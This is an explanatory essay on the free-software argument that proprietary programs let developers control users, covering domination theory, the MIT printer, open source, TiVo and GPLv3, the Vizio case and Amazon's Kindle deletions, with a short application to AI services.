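# The free-software argument that programs control their users, and its application to AI services

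## The argument and its terms

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a company may charge for a free program, and a program that costs nothing may not be free software. The American programmer Richard Stallman launched the free software movement in 1983. The next year he began work on GNU, a free operating system that millions of computers now run, mostly in combination with Linux. The movement's central claim, a political one, is that people who cannot inspect and change the programs they use are under the power of whoever can.

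Stallman first made that claim about programs that people ran on their own computers. AI assistants mostly run on companies' machines, and their models consist largely of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Whether the argument applies to them depends a good deal on what "control" and "power" mean in it.

### Source code and the four freedoms

Programmers write source code in a programming language, which Stallman, in *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, compares to English combined with algebra. For many programs, another program then translates the source code into executable code, a series of numbers that a computer can run efficiently but a person can barely follow. Someone who has only the executable can use the program, but has little hope of understanding how it works and even less of changing it.

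The movement's official definition, the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, treats source code as whatever form of a program people prefer to work in when they change it. That is a practical test, and it closes a loophole: a developer who scrambles the code before publishing it has not published source code at all. A program is free if its users have four freedoms:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
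- Freedom 1: to study how it works and change it, which requires the source code.
- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of their changed versions, which again requires the source code.

The numbering starts at zero because the list had only three freedoms around 1990. When the movement later saw that the freedom to run the program also needed stating, it put that freedom first and kept the other numbers unchanged. A program that lacks any of the four freedoms is nonfree, or proprietary. The label "open source", which dates from 1998, covers nearly the same programs, but its advocates argue from practical benefit, while Stallman argues from users' rights.

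Freedoms 0 and 1 give each user individual control over a program. Freedoms 2 and 3 add collective control, since one person can make a change and everyone else can adopt it. This matters because most people cannot program. When a correspondent on a mailing list raised this point, Stallman (2002), in *Is freedom useless to "the majority of users"*, answered that depending on a community is very different from "being at the mercy of a specific organization". For a non-programmer, control means being able to choose whom to ask for a change, so no single party can refuse on everyone's behalf. This is weaker than "the users control the program" suggests, and it only helps if somebody with the skill cares about the same problem.

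An author could grant all four freedoms by giving up copyright. But as the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains, a middleman could then alter the program and sell the result as a proprietary product, and buyers would have none of the freedoms the author intended for them. The movement's remedy is copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who passes the program on, changed or unchanged, to pass on the same freedoms with it. The movement has therefore always been willing to restrict what one person may do with a program in order to protect the next person who receives it. The GNU Project prefers copyleft but accepts software without it as free and ethical.

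### Stallman's argument, step by step

The idea is nearly as old as the movement. WordDisk, a mirror of Wikipedia, quotes a definition that the Free Software Foundation, the movement's main organisation, published in February 1986. It already gave a reason for letting people alter their software: they would then be in charge of it, "instead of it controlling you". In steps, the argument runs:

1. Either the users control the program or the program controls the users.
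2. The developer of a nonfree program controls that program.
3. So the developer of a nonfree program has power over its users.
4. Nobody should have that power.

If these steps are right, nonfree software is unjust whatever the developer does with it. Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, step 3 is supposed to follow from them, and step 4 is a moral claim.

In this argument, saying that a machine controls people means that its owner controls them through it. The machine doesn't need a will of its own. Stallman says explicitly that the owner controls the program "and through it, exercises power over its users". For example, if a company sells a word processor that cannot save files in a rival's format, the program restricts the user, but the company decided on the restriction.

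Taken literally, the either/or in step 1 is false, because users and developers can each control part of what a program does. Somebody who uses a nonfree spreadsheet decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer, while the developer decides which functions exist, how the program stores files and what information it sends back to the company. The either/or holds under Stallman's definition, which says users have full control of a program only when they have all four freedoms and counts a program that lacks any of them as controlling its users.

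A more charitable reading is about whose decision stands when the user and the developer disagree. If the user wants a feature gone and the developer wants it kept, it stays. On that reading, step 1 is roughly true, at least for users who keep using the program. How much such disagreements matter remains open and will vary a lot from program to program.

The charitable reading also explains an odd-looking passage in the official definition. The GNU Project counts a program as free even if it rejects sensible input for no good reason, because users can remove the nuisance and share the repaired version. A program is nonfree because only its developer may correct its behaviour, not because it behaves badly. Stallman also has no objection to a programmer keeping a program secret for private use. In his view, the wrong begins when the programmer gives other people a copy without the freedoms.

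Stallman often supports the remaining step, the moral one, by pointing to abuse. He argues that power tempts developers, and he cites a directory that listed around 600 malicious functions in proprietary software as of April 2023. This is evidence that nonfree software often does harm, but an honest developer could reply that it has nothing to do with them. Stallman objects to the honest developer's power too, calling such power "unjust in itself". In *Keep Control of Your Computing, So It Doesn't Control You!*, he describes the proprietary programs of the 1980s as less abusive than today's, but concludes that the users' position was wrong "even absent such abuse".

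In *Freedom or Power?*, Stallman and the programmer Bradley Kuhn offer a reason why a developer's control over users would be wrong even if it hurt nobody. They define freedom as being able to make decisions that affect mainly yourself, and power as being able to make decisions that affect others more than you. A developer who chooses a proprietary licence is deciding about other people's computing, so on these definitions the "freedom" to choose any licence is a form of power. They add that competition between proprietary companies would not help, because "a choice of masters is not freedom." The line between freedom and power is blurrier than they make it sound, because the choice of licence may also decide whether the developer earns a living.

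### Power that nobody abuses

The comparison with masters has a long history in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is a leading figure in the revival of a Roman conception of freedom, which its adherents call republican after the Roman republic. To be free, on this conception, is to have no master. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes the definition of domination that Pettit gave in 1996. One party dominates another to the extent that it:

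- has the capacity to interfere,
- can do so at will and with impunity, and
- can do so in certain choices that are the other party's to make.

On this view, a person can be unfree even if the interference never happens. In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Pettit retells the Roman example of a slave whose master is kindly, gentle and very gullible. The slave does more or less as he likes and can easily outwit the master. To the Romans he was still unfree, because he had a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives a modern example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but who lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker has latitude but not liberty, because that latitude depends on the employer's continuing goodwill.

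Stallman objects to a software company's power over its users even when the company doesn't abuse it. Comparing the company to the employer makes this objection much easier to understand. Users of a well-behaved nonfree program may get everything they want from it, but only with the company's permission.

This reading comes from philosophers. Stallman himself writes of control, power and yokes, and does not rest his case on Pettit. The philosophers mostly write about other technologies. Hamilton discusses advertising and social media algorithms, and Hoeksema (2025), in *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination*, discusses digital platforms. Extending the definition to nonfree programs is a reconstruction. It fits Stallman's argument in one important way, because Pettit and his allies hold that only agents, meaning people or organised groups, can dominate. A program's owner can therefore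 be somebody's master, though the program itself cannot. Pettit also allows that people may be dominated without knowing it, as is common among those who cannot see what their software does.

The definition fits some kinds of software better than others. According to Pettit, interference includes removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A company that can update a program over the internet can do all of these things, for example by deleting a function, starting to charge for it, or mislabeling a button. Stallman reports that Windows and Google Chrome for Windows both contain a back door that lets a company change the program remotely without asking the user.

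The domination reading is weakest for the software that Stallman first had in mind, such as a nonfree program on a floppy disk in 1985. Once the customer had taken the disk home, the developer could refuse to fix the program and could sue people for copying it, but could not alter that copy. The reading is stronger when the developer keeps a live connection to the program.

Pettit's account also supports a wider range of remedies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), republicans of Pettit's school deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all, and look for external checks. The four freedoms would be one such check, since users who can change the program need not care much what the developer wants. A law that penalized the developer for certain changes would be another, and Hamilton demands mechanisms that hold algorithms and their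 developers to account. Someone could therefore accept the whole diagnosis of nonfree software and still prefer regulation to access to the source code.

The standard objection to this is that it makes domination too common to be worth complaining about, since nearly everyone can interfere with somebody. Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. It arises easily with software, because a user who dislikes a program can stop using it. Hoeksema discusses a proposal by the philosopher Christopher McCammon that domination depends on how hard it is to refuse. A shop clerk who won't sell you sweets has no real power over you, but a dealer who supplies an addict has power over the addict. By that standard, a note-taking program that its user could replace in an afternoon gives its developer very little power, while a program that holds ten years of a clinic's records gives its developer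 a lot.

Hoeksema doubts that anyone can draw the line sharply. He also uses the idea of "micro-domination", in which many small powers, each too trivial to contest, add up to a serious loss of freedom. That seems a fair description of using dozens of programs, but it shows only that their combined power may matter. It does not establish Stallman's claim that every nonfree program is an injustice.

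### How a developer makes and serves a language model

A language model is a system that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, the training data, by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each round of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, to improve later predictions. A model typically has billions of weights, which nobody writes by hand and nobody, including the developer, can read line by line. The next step, fine-tuning, is further training, often on example answers or people's ratings of answers, that changes the existing model's behaviour and can turn it into an assistant. To offer the model as a service, an operator (usually the developer, sometimes another company) loads the weights onto its servers. When a user sends a question, the operator's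 software adds a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. The model then produces its answer piece by piece, and the server sends it back. The operator can change the assistant by fine-tuning the model again, swapping in a different model, or rewriting the system prompt, which may take only a minute. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. People who have such an open-weight model, and hardware strong enough to run it, can act as their own operator.

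Stallman uses the term "Service as a Software Substitute" (SaaSS) for having someone else's server do computing that you could do with your own copy of a program. He considers it the same injustice as nonfree software.

### Four questions for each case

Anyone who has the source code of a conventional program and permission to use it is well placed to exercise every kind of control over the program. But someone can have one kind of control over an AI system without having another, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

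1. Who can change the system? This is the factual core of Stallman's argument. For an AI service the answer may name several parties, since one company can hold the weights while another writes the system prompt.

2. Who can see what it does? Source code lets a programmer both read a program and change it. Weights allow the second without much of the first: a person who has downloaded a model can fine-tune it and still be unable to say why it gives the answers it gives.

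3. Can the user undo a change, or leave? A user who can restore last month's version, or move to another program at little cost, has much less to fear from the developer. Kuhn and Stallman would object that moving from one proprietary program to another only changes the master. Even so, it affects how much any one master can get away with.

4. Who else bears the consequences if the user has control? Somebody who rewrites their own text editor affects hardly anyone else. Somebody who strips the safeguards out of a model that can help with cyberattacks may affect a great many people, and by Kuhn and Stallman's own definition that decision looks less like freedom and more like power.

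## The MIT printer: why withholding source code was called a wrong

Stallman has told many audiences about a laser printer at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he began work in 1971. The fullest account is in *Free as in Freedom (2.0)* (Williams and Stallman, 2010), a biography that the journalist Sam Williams wrote and Stallman later revised. Stallman corrected what he knew to be wrong and relied on Williams for most of the rest. He also kept all the quotations that criticised him, sometimes adding a rebuttal. Williams's interviews with other people are therefore a useful check on Stallman's memory.

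### Two printers and a refusal

Xerox gave the lab a graphics printer around 1977. In *Why Software Should Be Free*, Stallman recalls that free software ran it and that the lab's programmers added many features. The printer sometimes jammed, and people who had sent it documents over the network only found out when they went to collect them. Stallman couldn't fix the mechanics, so he changed the software. The small computer that drove the printer then checked it periodically and reported any jam to the lab's main computer, which sent a message to everyone with a document waiting. Two or three people would turn up within a minute or two, and usually at least one of them knew what to do. Williams and Stallman estimate that this saved the lab's staff 10 or 15 minutes of walking a week.

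Xerox later gave the lab a much better printer, an early laser model that its engineers had adapted from a fast photocopier. It printed about a page a second and cut a 20-minute job to two minutes, but it often jammed. Someone using a photocopier is normally there to clear the paper, but this printer's users were in other rooms. One day around 1980, Stallman went to collect a 50-page document an hour after sending it and found four pages of somebody else's. He thought of reusing his old fix but discovered that Xerox had supplied the printer's software only in executable form.

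In his essay, Stallman writes that Xerox "was uninterested in fixing" such problems and chose to prevent the lab from doing so. The biography's account is more favorable to Xerox. In it, Stallman says he never asked the company for the source code. He assumed Xerox had left it out on purpose, and felt that after such a gift he "could not say they owed us something more". The Free Software Foundation's recent retelling, *Your digital life isn't yours* by the activist Jason Self (2025), overstates the difficulty by calling the problem "impossible to solve". A programmer could in principle have worked out what the executable did. Williams and Stallman say only that this might have taken longer than the time lost to five years of jams.

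Stallman then heard that a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University had the source code. When he next had business there, he went to the man's office and asked for a copy. The man said he had promised not to give Stallman one, and Stallman walked out without another word. By Stallman's account, the researcher had signed a nondisclosure agreement, a contract in which Xerox let him see the code and he agreed to keep it secret.

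The evidence for this conversation is Stallman's memory, and he doesn't remember the man's name or the time of year. Brian Reid, a former doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, thinks the man was probably Robert Sproull, the main developer of the printer software at Xerox before he moved to the university. Sproull told Williams that he had "absolutely no recollection of the incident". Reid also recalls that Sproull's code was new and that Xerox was trying to build a commercial product on it, so the company "would have been insane to give away the source code". If Reid is right, Stallman may have wanted an older program than the one Sproull refused to share, and neither man asked which version the other meant.

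Stallman's complaint is mainly about the researcher's promise not to share the code, so a mix-up over versions would matter little to it. Stallman says he might have thought the man a jerk and left it there if he had refused for personal reasons. But the researcher had agreed in advance to refuse everybody, and this troubled Stallman, who said in a 2001 speech that the promise covered "just about the entire population of the planet Earth".

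### From the refusal to GNU

The printer led only indirectly to the GNU Project. In the early 1980s Symbolics, a company that sold computers designed at the lab, hired away most of the lab's programmers. In March 1982 it stopped sharing its software improvements with a rival through MIT. Stallman spent much of the next two years writing his own equivalents of Symbolics' new features so that the rival could keep up. Meanwhile the manufacturer of the lab's main computer discontinued the series, which made the lab's own operating system obsolete. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman writes that the modern machines of the time all had nonfree operating systems, and that customers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement even to get an executable copy.

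Stallman could have signed a nondisclosure agreement and taken a well-paid job. But someone at Carnegie Mellon had refused him the printer's source code because of such an agreement, and he felt unable to do the same to everyone else. He also considered leaving computing, which would have kept his conscience clear but changed nothing for other users. Instead he decided to write an operating system that anyone could have without making such a promise.

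Stallman announced GNU in September 1983 and resigned from MIT in January 1984 so that the university could not claim to own the code. The head of the lab let him keep using its machines. For a while he used Unix, which was proprietary. He justified this by analogy with violence in self-defence, saying it was an evil, but permissible if it helped other people stop using Unix. By 1990 GNU was nearly complete except for a kernel, the core program that manages the machine for all the others. Linux, a kernel by the Finnish student Linus Torvalds, filled the gap after he made it free software in 1992.

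### An argument from waste

In *Why Software Should Be Free*, Stallman proposes to judge the ownership of software by weighing its benefits and harms to society as a whole. He first separates writing a program from restricting its use, though software companies usually do both. Everyone agrees that writing useful programs is good. But he argues that once a program exists, restricting it only does harm, because fewer people use the program, none of them can adapt or repair it, and other programmers can't learn from it or build on it.

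The loss from reduced use is the easiest to calculate, because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make. Paying for a copy only moves money from one person to another, but when somebody decides not to pay and goes without, that person loses and nobody gains. Suppose 1,000 people would each get $100 of benefit from a program, another 1,000 would each get $30, and the owner charges $80. The second thousand go without it, and society loses $30,000 of benefit.

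Stallman gives two examples of what is lost when people can't adapt a program. One is the laser printer. The other is a friend who spent six months at a bank writing a program much like one already on the market. She believed she could easily have adapted the existing program, and the bank was willing to pay, but the source code was secret.

He compares this to paying for roads with a toll booth on every street corner. The tolls would raise money and give someone a reason to build good roads, but they would also slow every journey, and the booths would cost money to build and run. He concludes that society should pay for roads in some other way. However, he concedes that a toll road is normally better than no road, and that a program people will pay for probably does some net material good.

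Given that concession, the argument may show that a proprietary program is worse than the same program with the four freedoms, but it can't show that a proprietary program is worse than no program. To support the stronger claim, Stallman adds what he calls psychosocial harm, such as the damage to public spirit when people promise not to share with their neighbours. He says there is no limit to how large this harm can be, but he doesn't try to measure it. This is the weakest step in the essay, since an unlimited and unmeasured harm could outweigh any benefit.

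Judged by consequences alone, the printer is a fairly mild case. The lab lost its jam messages but gained a machine ten times as fast. It would have been better off still with the source code, but a loss of 10 or 15 minutes a week is hard to call a great injustice.

### An argument from rights

Stallman's other argument doesn't depend on how much time the lab lost. In *The GNU Project* he writes that GNU would have had a social and an ethical advantage over Unix even without a technical one. A section of *GNU & The Free Software Foundation* (Stallman, 2004), a talk he gave at Google, is headed "No software is better than nonfree software". That claim contradicts the toll-road concession if both are about material benefit, so it needs a different kind of support.

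In the talk he gives separate reasons for two freedoms. People need the freedom to copy a program so that they can help their neighbours, and the freedom to change it so that they control their own computers. Both freedoms were missing in the printer story, where the lab could not change the software in its own machine and a colleague who had the code was not free to share it.

If someone proved that proprietary companies produce more and better programs, the argument from waste would fail, but the argument from rights would still hold. It would be harder to accept, since people would have to put up with worse tools for the sake of their freedom, but Stallman already asks them to do that. If instead nobody had a moral claim to change and share programs, the argument from waste would still favour free software in many cases. Each case would require weighing benefits against harms, and a proprietary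 program that nobody would otherwise have written would be acceptable. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky also distinguish between cases in *Free, Source-Code-Available, or Proprietary*, arguing that different categories of software raise different ethical concerns.

In *The Social Disutility of Software Ownership*, the philosopher David Douglas (2011) considered separately whether withholding each right from users harms society. He agrees that withholding rights generally does some harm, but finds it serious enough to overrule the owner only for the rights to duplicate, modify and imitate a program. He concludes that owners may still keep the source code secret and stop users from distributing the program or reusing parts of it in new ones. On this view, the lab was entitled to modify Xerox's program, but Xerox didn't have to provide the source code.

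Even without source code, the right to modify a program is worth something. The lab also used Scribe, a text-formatting program that Reid had written and sold to a company, with a hidden timer that disabled unpaid copies after 90 days. When the lab's copy stopped working, a programmer named Howard Cannon found the timer in the executable and removed it. This took him hours, even though he was removing only one deliberate fault. Adding a feature to the printer's software would have been a much bigger job, so for most purposes Douglas's owner could grant the right to modify and give up very little.

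In *Introduction to Decoding Liberation* (2007), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the computer scientist Scott Dexter defend free software on wider grounds. They observe that in older technology, whoever controlled the hardware controlled what it did. With software, one party can control the hardware while another controls what it does. The printer is a good example, because the lab had the machine while Xerox kept the practical means of changing its behaviour. Chopra and Dexter also argue that science depends on open criticism, so secret code damages computing as a science, and that economic benefits don't make up for this damage. Their argument seems right for programs that produce published research, but it is much less obvious why it should apply to a payroll program.

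### Ownership, consent and incentives

One argument for letting Xerox decide who sees the program is that its engineers wrote it. People usually defend this argument by saying either that work gives the author a title to the result or that the author deserves it as a reward. Stallman replies that programmers can't be so attached to their work, since they willingly sign it over to an employer for a salary. This reply is weak, because owning something includes the right to sell it. His argument from copyright is stronger. The United States Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress, and the Supreme Court has described its purpose as benefit to the public. Stallman concludes that copyright is an artificial monopoly that the public grants for its own good and may therefore limit.

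But Stallman also holds that law should follow ethics, so the Constitution can't settle the moral question for him. And Xerox didn't need copyright to keep its source code secret. Without copyright, the lab could have copied the executable freely but would still have lacked the source code. Stallman's movement also relies on authors' power to set terms, because copyleft is a condition in a copyright licence. Chopra, in *A comparative ethical assessment of free software licensing schemes*, judges copyleft licences morally superior because they protect users' freedoms most effectively. That position is consistent, but it assumes that an author's terms are only as good as what they do for users.

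A defender of Xerox could add that the company gave the lab a faster printer and took nothing away, and that giving someone less than you could have does not wrong them. If the complaint is about the gift, this is hard to answer, and Stallman's remark about what Xerox owed the lab supports this argument. The complaint about Carnegie Mellon is stronger because Xerox did more than decline to help. Its contract prevented someone there who had the code from sharing it, whether or not he wanted to.

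The researcher had agreed to that contract, just as users agree to the licences of the programs they install, but Stallman argues that such promises also harm people who did not make them. His lab had signed nothing and still went without the code, from which he concluded that "nondisclosure agreements have victims". In the Google talk he applies the same reasoning to ordinary licences. If someone has promised not to copy a program and a friend asks for a copy, they must either break the promise or let the friend down. Stallman considers breaking it the lesser evil, but says that the right course is to refuse the program in the first place. This rule was hard to follow in 1983, when he knew of no lawful way to run a modern computer without making such a promise.

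This works well for sharing and less well for control. An experienced programmer might buy a nonfree photo editor knowing that she will never be able to change it. The control she gives up is mostly her own, so her decision is an exercise of freedom by Kuhn and Stallman's definition, which covers decisions that mainly affect the person making them. In *Comments on Roderick Long's Article*, Stallman says it is wrong to deny people these freedoms, whether by copyright or by contract, but that repeats the conclusion without explaining why her agreement doesn't count. Someone who follows Pettit could say that a person who agrees to have a master still has one. That may well be true, but it would take a further argument to show that the developer has wronged her.

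The objection that people need a financial incentive to write software predates the printer incident. In 1976 Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, wrote an open letter to hobbyists who were copying his company's programs. "Who can afford to do professional work for nothing?" he asked, and which of them would spend three man-years on a program and then give it away? Stallman replies that this compares proprietary software with no software and ignores every other way of paying for it. He notes that universities and hardware manufacturers employ programmers, that customers pay for teaching and custom changes, and that many people enjoy programming enough to do it for modest pay. He earned part of his own living from such work. In 1985 he sold his text editor, GNU Emacs, on tape for $150 a copy. By the middle of that year he was getting eight to ten orders a month, even though anyone with a copy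 could pass it on for free.

Stallman admits that less software would appear at first if copyright no longer rewarded it, but he expects each program to be more useful. Nobody knew how much less software there would be. *Is unauthorized copying of software theft?* points out that the usual argument for incentives rests on empirical claims that people seldom examine, and that Stallman had no data for his opposite claim either.

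The success of GNU and Linux has since disproved the extreme version of the objection, that nobody would write serious software without exclusive rights. It has not disproved the more moderate version, that programs that are dull to write and have few users might be scarce if all software were free. An operating system with millions of users provides little evidence about such programs. GNU/Linux is also an imperfect test because companies such as IBM supported it partly to sell other products that run on it, many of them proprietary.

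The objection only partly fits Xerox. The company wanted to sell printers, and a printer needs software whether or not the maker keeps the code secret. Secrecy protected its lead over competitors, who could otherwise have copied the code cheaply. With a smaller lead, Xerox might have invested less, but it would hardly have sold the printer without software.

### The open-source split

By the late 1990s many people were using free software simply because it worked well. In 1998 part of the community started calling it "open source", and the programmer Eric Raymond phoned Stallman to ask him to adopt the new name. Stallman said he would think about it, and declined the next day. He accepted one reason for the change, that newcomers took "free" to mean "costing nothing", but he objected to the plan to win over businesses by no longer talking about freedom.

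Open-source advocates can fairly say that their argument was different, not just more timid. As Chopra and Dexter describe it, they argue that open development produces better programs than closed development, and should therefore replace much proprietary software, though not all of it, through ordinary competition. On this view, a company that hides its source code may be making a mistake and may end up with a worse product, but it does not wrong its customers. A manager can check this argument by comparing programs, and can act on it without accepting any theory of users' rights.

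The two positions lead to different choices when a nonfree program is the better one. KDE, a set of desktop programs for GNU/Linux, was free software, but between 1996 and 1998 it depended on Qt, a nonfree library of ready-made code. Some distributors included both because people wanted a good desktop. In 1997 the GNU Project started work on GNOME, an entirely free desktop, and encouraged a separate effort to replace Qt. Someone who cares only about quality would doubt that rebuilding what already works is a good use of programmers' time, while someone who thinks nonfree software is unjust would consider it necessary. In November 1998 Qt's developers announced a freer licence, and Stallman suspects that the pressure helped.

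He also had a practical worry about relying on quality. Patents sometimes keep a feature out of free software for years, and people who chose free software expecting it to be technically better will then see it as a failure. Self goes further in *The Free Software Movement as a Digital Civil Rights Struggle* (2025), asking readers to set aside any notion of a superior development model and think of the movement as a campaign for justice.

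Stallman still considered nonfree software unjust in 2026. In *The FOSS Force Interview With Richard Stallman*, he told the journalist Christine Hall that open-source supporters had developed useful free software but "never agreed that a nonfree program is unjust for subjugating users". He also said that most people he encounters have heard only of open source and believe he supports it.

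## TiVo and the Kindle: devices that obey their maker

Xerox withheld the source code for the MIT lab's printer, so the lab could not change the printer's software. About twenty years later, TiVo sold a video recorder that ran copyleft software. TiVo published the source code, as the licence required, but its later recorders ran only the versions TiVo approved. In July 2009 Amazon exercised a different kind of control when it remotely deleted books from customers' Kindles.

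### How the TiVo recorder checked its software

TiVo shipped its first recorders to shops in March 1999. They stored television on a hard disk, so viewers could pause a live programme or skip the advertisements. Their operating system used the Linux kernel and several GNU programs. Linux is licensed under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft licence.

TiVo chose this software because it wanted "control of each and every line of source code", as its co-founder Jim Barton explained in *TiVo-lution*, a 2006 article. When a serious bug appeared, its engineers needed to trace it without depending on a supplier. Stallman had wanted the printer's source code for much the same reason. Barton (2003) writes in *From Server Room to Living Room* that TiVo published its changes to Linux and that many of them went into later versions of the kernel. The company kept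 its recording application and hardware drivers proprietary.

In the 2003 article, Barton calls the recorder "of necessity a closed system". TiVo made no profit on the hardware, and by 2006 was losing money on it, so it depended on subscriptions. If people bought the cheap recorder and ran somebody else's software on it, TiVo might never recover the cost. It also wanted to be able to stop viewers from sharing recordings.

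The lock relied on digital signatures. TiVo held a private key, which is a secret number, and used it to compute a signature for each piece of software it approved. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact file, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one. If somebody changes the file at all, the old signature no longer fits. Barton describes the check that TiVo used from its second series of recorders onwards:

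1. When the recorder gets power, it runs start-up code from a secure memory chip, which also holds TiVo's public key.
2. The start-up code checks that it is itself intact, loads the operating system from the disk and checks TiVo's signature on it.
3. If the signature is valid, the operating system starts. It contains signatures for every program it may run and for some other important files.
4. Before starting a program, the operating system checks that nobody has modified the file.

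An owner could download TiVo's version of Linux, fix a bug in it and compile the result. But the owner had no private key, so the new version would fail at step 2.

Stallman named this practice "tivoization". In a talk that Coding Horror's *Tivoization and the GPL* quotes, he said that an owner could install a changed version but "it won't run at all". Bradley Kühn (also spelled Kuhn), who wrote *Freedom or Power?* with Stallman, disputes this. He led the Free Software Foundation's dealings with TiVo over the licence from 2002. In *"Tivoization" & Your Right to Install Under Copyleft & GPL* (2021), Kühn recalls that TiVo had left out some of the installation scripts but supplied them when asked, and owners could then reinstall Linux. He says the trouble began with the third series, in 2006. A changed system still ran on those recorders, but TiVo's own application would not work with it, so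 the owner had a small computer that could no longer record television.

Barton partly supports him. In 2003 Barton wrote that people could build their own kernel, load it on some models and still run TiVo's application. But the check Barton described in a 2006 article rejects an unsigned operating system before any application starts. Kühn, who last examined TiVo's compliance in late 2003, nevertheless reads that article as agreeing with him. The two men may be describing different models. On either account, owners of the later recorders had to choose between changing the free software and keeping a working TiVo.

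TiVo owners therefore could not use their right to change the code on their own recorders, though anyone could study the kernel, use parts of it on another machine and share the result. Studying it was of limited use, because owners who could not install what they compiled had trouble confirming that the recorder ran the published source.

That mattered for privacy, because the recorder contacted TiVo's servers daily to fetch programme listings, could receive new software the same way, and could upload a record of what people had watched. Barton says that TiVo took care to make those records anonymous, for example by giving the files random names and erasing their creation times. Stallman told the news site LinuxDevices that TiVo blocked changes partly so that it could "spy" on viewers. Barton may well be right about the anonymity, but an owner who doubted him could not switch to a version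 that sent nothing and keep the recorder working as a TiVo.

### Version 3 of the GPL and Torvalds's objection

The Free Software Foundation responded in 2007 with version 3 of the GPL. Anyone who sells a consumer device containing GPLv3 software must supply "installation information", meaning whatever an owner needs to install a modified version of that software on the device. According to the GNU Project's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3*, this may be a set of instructions, a cryptographic key or a way past a check in the hardware. Early drafts had treated the signing key as part of the source code. In the 2007 Linux mailing-list thread *mea culpa on the meaning of Tivoization*, Alexandre Oliva guessed that the foundation dropped this definition because a court was less likely to accept it.

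The information must also be enough to keep the changed software working, so a manufacturer may not disable it "solely because modification has been made". Stallman told Kühn in 2012 that he wrote this passage specifically to keep the proprietary programs on the device working too. Kühn thinks that is a mistake, because people have a good reason to install a free application if the proprietary one stops working.

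The GNU Project's *Why Upgrade to GPLv3* explains that the rule covers any product that consumers might be expected to use, even occasionally, but allows locks on products made almost exclusively for organisations. The licence also exempts software in a chip that even the manufacturer cannot rewrite. It forbids a manufacturer from keeping the ability to install changed software while denying that ability to the owner.

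Version 3 of the GPL lets a manufacturer add any feature, so long as the owner is equally free to remove it. This includes digital restrictions management (DRM), Stallman's name for what publishers call digital rights management. DRM features limit what people can do with the data on their own machines, for example by preventing a player from copying a film. Stallman argues that competition cannot protect owners from these restrictions, because the United States and many other countries forbid the sale of DVD players without the official ones.

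Linus Torvalds kept Linux under version 2 of the GPL. In *GPLv2 affirmation…*, a December 2025 post, he writes that the kernel's licence covers the software and "does not extend to the hardware it runs on", just as it does not cover the programs people run on the kernel. Linux Journal's *The Pet Peevo with TiVo* defends the company on similar grounds, arguing that customers may modify a recorder they have bought, but that TiVo put only software under the GPL and has no duty to make modification easy.

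This is a serious objection. Somebody who contributes a few hundred lines to a kernel has a fair claim to set terms for those lines, but it is less clear why they should also decide how a factory designs a television. By Kuhn and Stallman's own definition, deciding about other people's products looks like power. A defender of version 3 can reply that customers own the machines they have paid for, so the manufacturer is the one still making decisions about somebody else's property. Kuhn adds that Stallman wanted to repair the printer MIT already had, not build another one to run the code on. That explains the purpose of copyleft well, but leaves open whether a copyright licence is the right way to achieve it.

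There is also a practical argument for Torvalds's choice. Corbet (2026), in *GPLv2 and installation requirements*, suggests that much of the industry might have abandoned Linux and stopped funding it if the kernel had adopted version 3, and that "a kernel that is not used provides no freedom at all." Nobody can check what would have happened. Even if he is right, his argument concerns how much freedom a licence can secure in practice, and someone could accept it and still think that TiVo wronged its customers.

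In December 2025 a California judge agreed with Torvalds about what version 2 requires. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licences, had sued the television maker Vizio in 2021. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), the Orange County Superior Court held that Vizio must provide source code that people can change and use in other applications, but does not have to let them reinstall changed software on its televisions and have the sets keep working properly.

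The Software Freedom Conservancy replied in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed otherwise. Corbet thinks the truth is more complicated. In its complaint, the charity says that owners with the source code could remove surveillance features and keep old televisions up to date, both of which require installing modified software. The judge did not decide the narrower claim that version 2 entitles owners to install and run at least the copyleft parts, even if the rest of the device stops working. The Free Software Foundation confirmed that reading to Kühn in 2020. According to PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial*, the wider dispute over whether Vizio must hand over complete source code was due to go before a jury in August 2026.

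### The books Amazon deleted

In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from its own systems and from the Kindle e-readers of customers who had bought them, and refunded their money. Italie reported in *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (2009) that someone without the rights to the books had put them on sale through Amazon's self-service platform, and that Amazon deleted them after the rights holder complained.

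One customer, Charles Slater, had paid 99 cents for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. CBC News (2009) quotes him as saying he had never imagined that Amazon had the right, or "even the ability", to delete something he had already bought. Amazon said it would change its systems so that it would not remove books from customers' devices "in these circumstances". Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, then apologised (eWeek, *Amazon CEO Bezos Apologizes for Orwell Deletion from Kindle*).

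A lawsuit followed within two weeks. The plaintiff was Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old who had bought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for his summer homework (Geist, 2009, *Amazon Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Kindle Deletion*). In September, Amazon offered customers new copies with their annotations restored, or a gift certificate or cheque for $30 (Helft, 2009, *Amazon.com Offers to Replace Copies of Orwell Book*).

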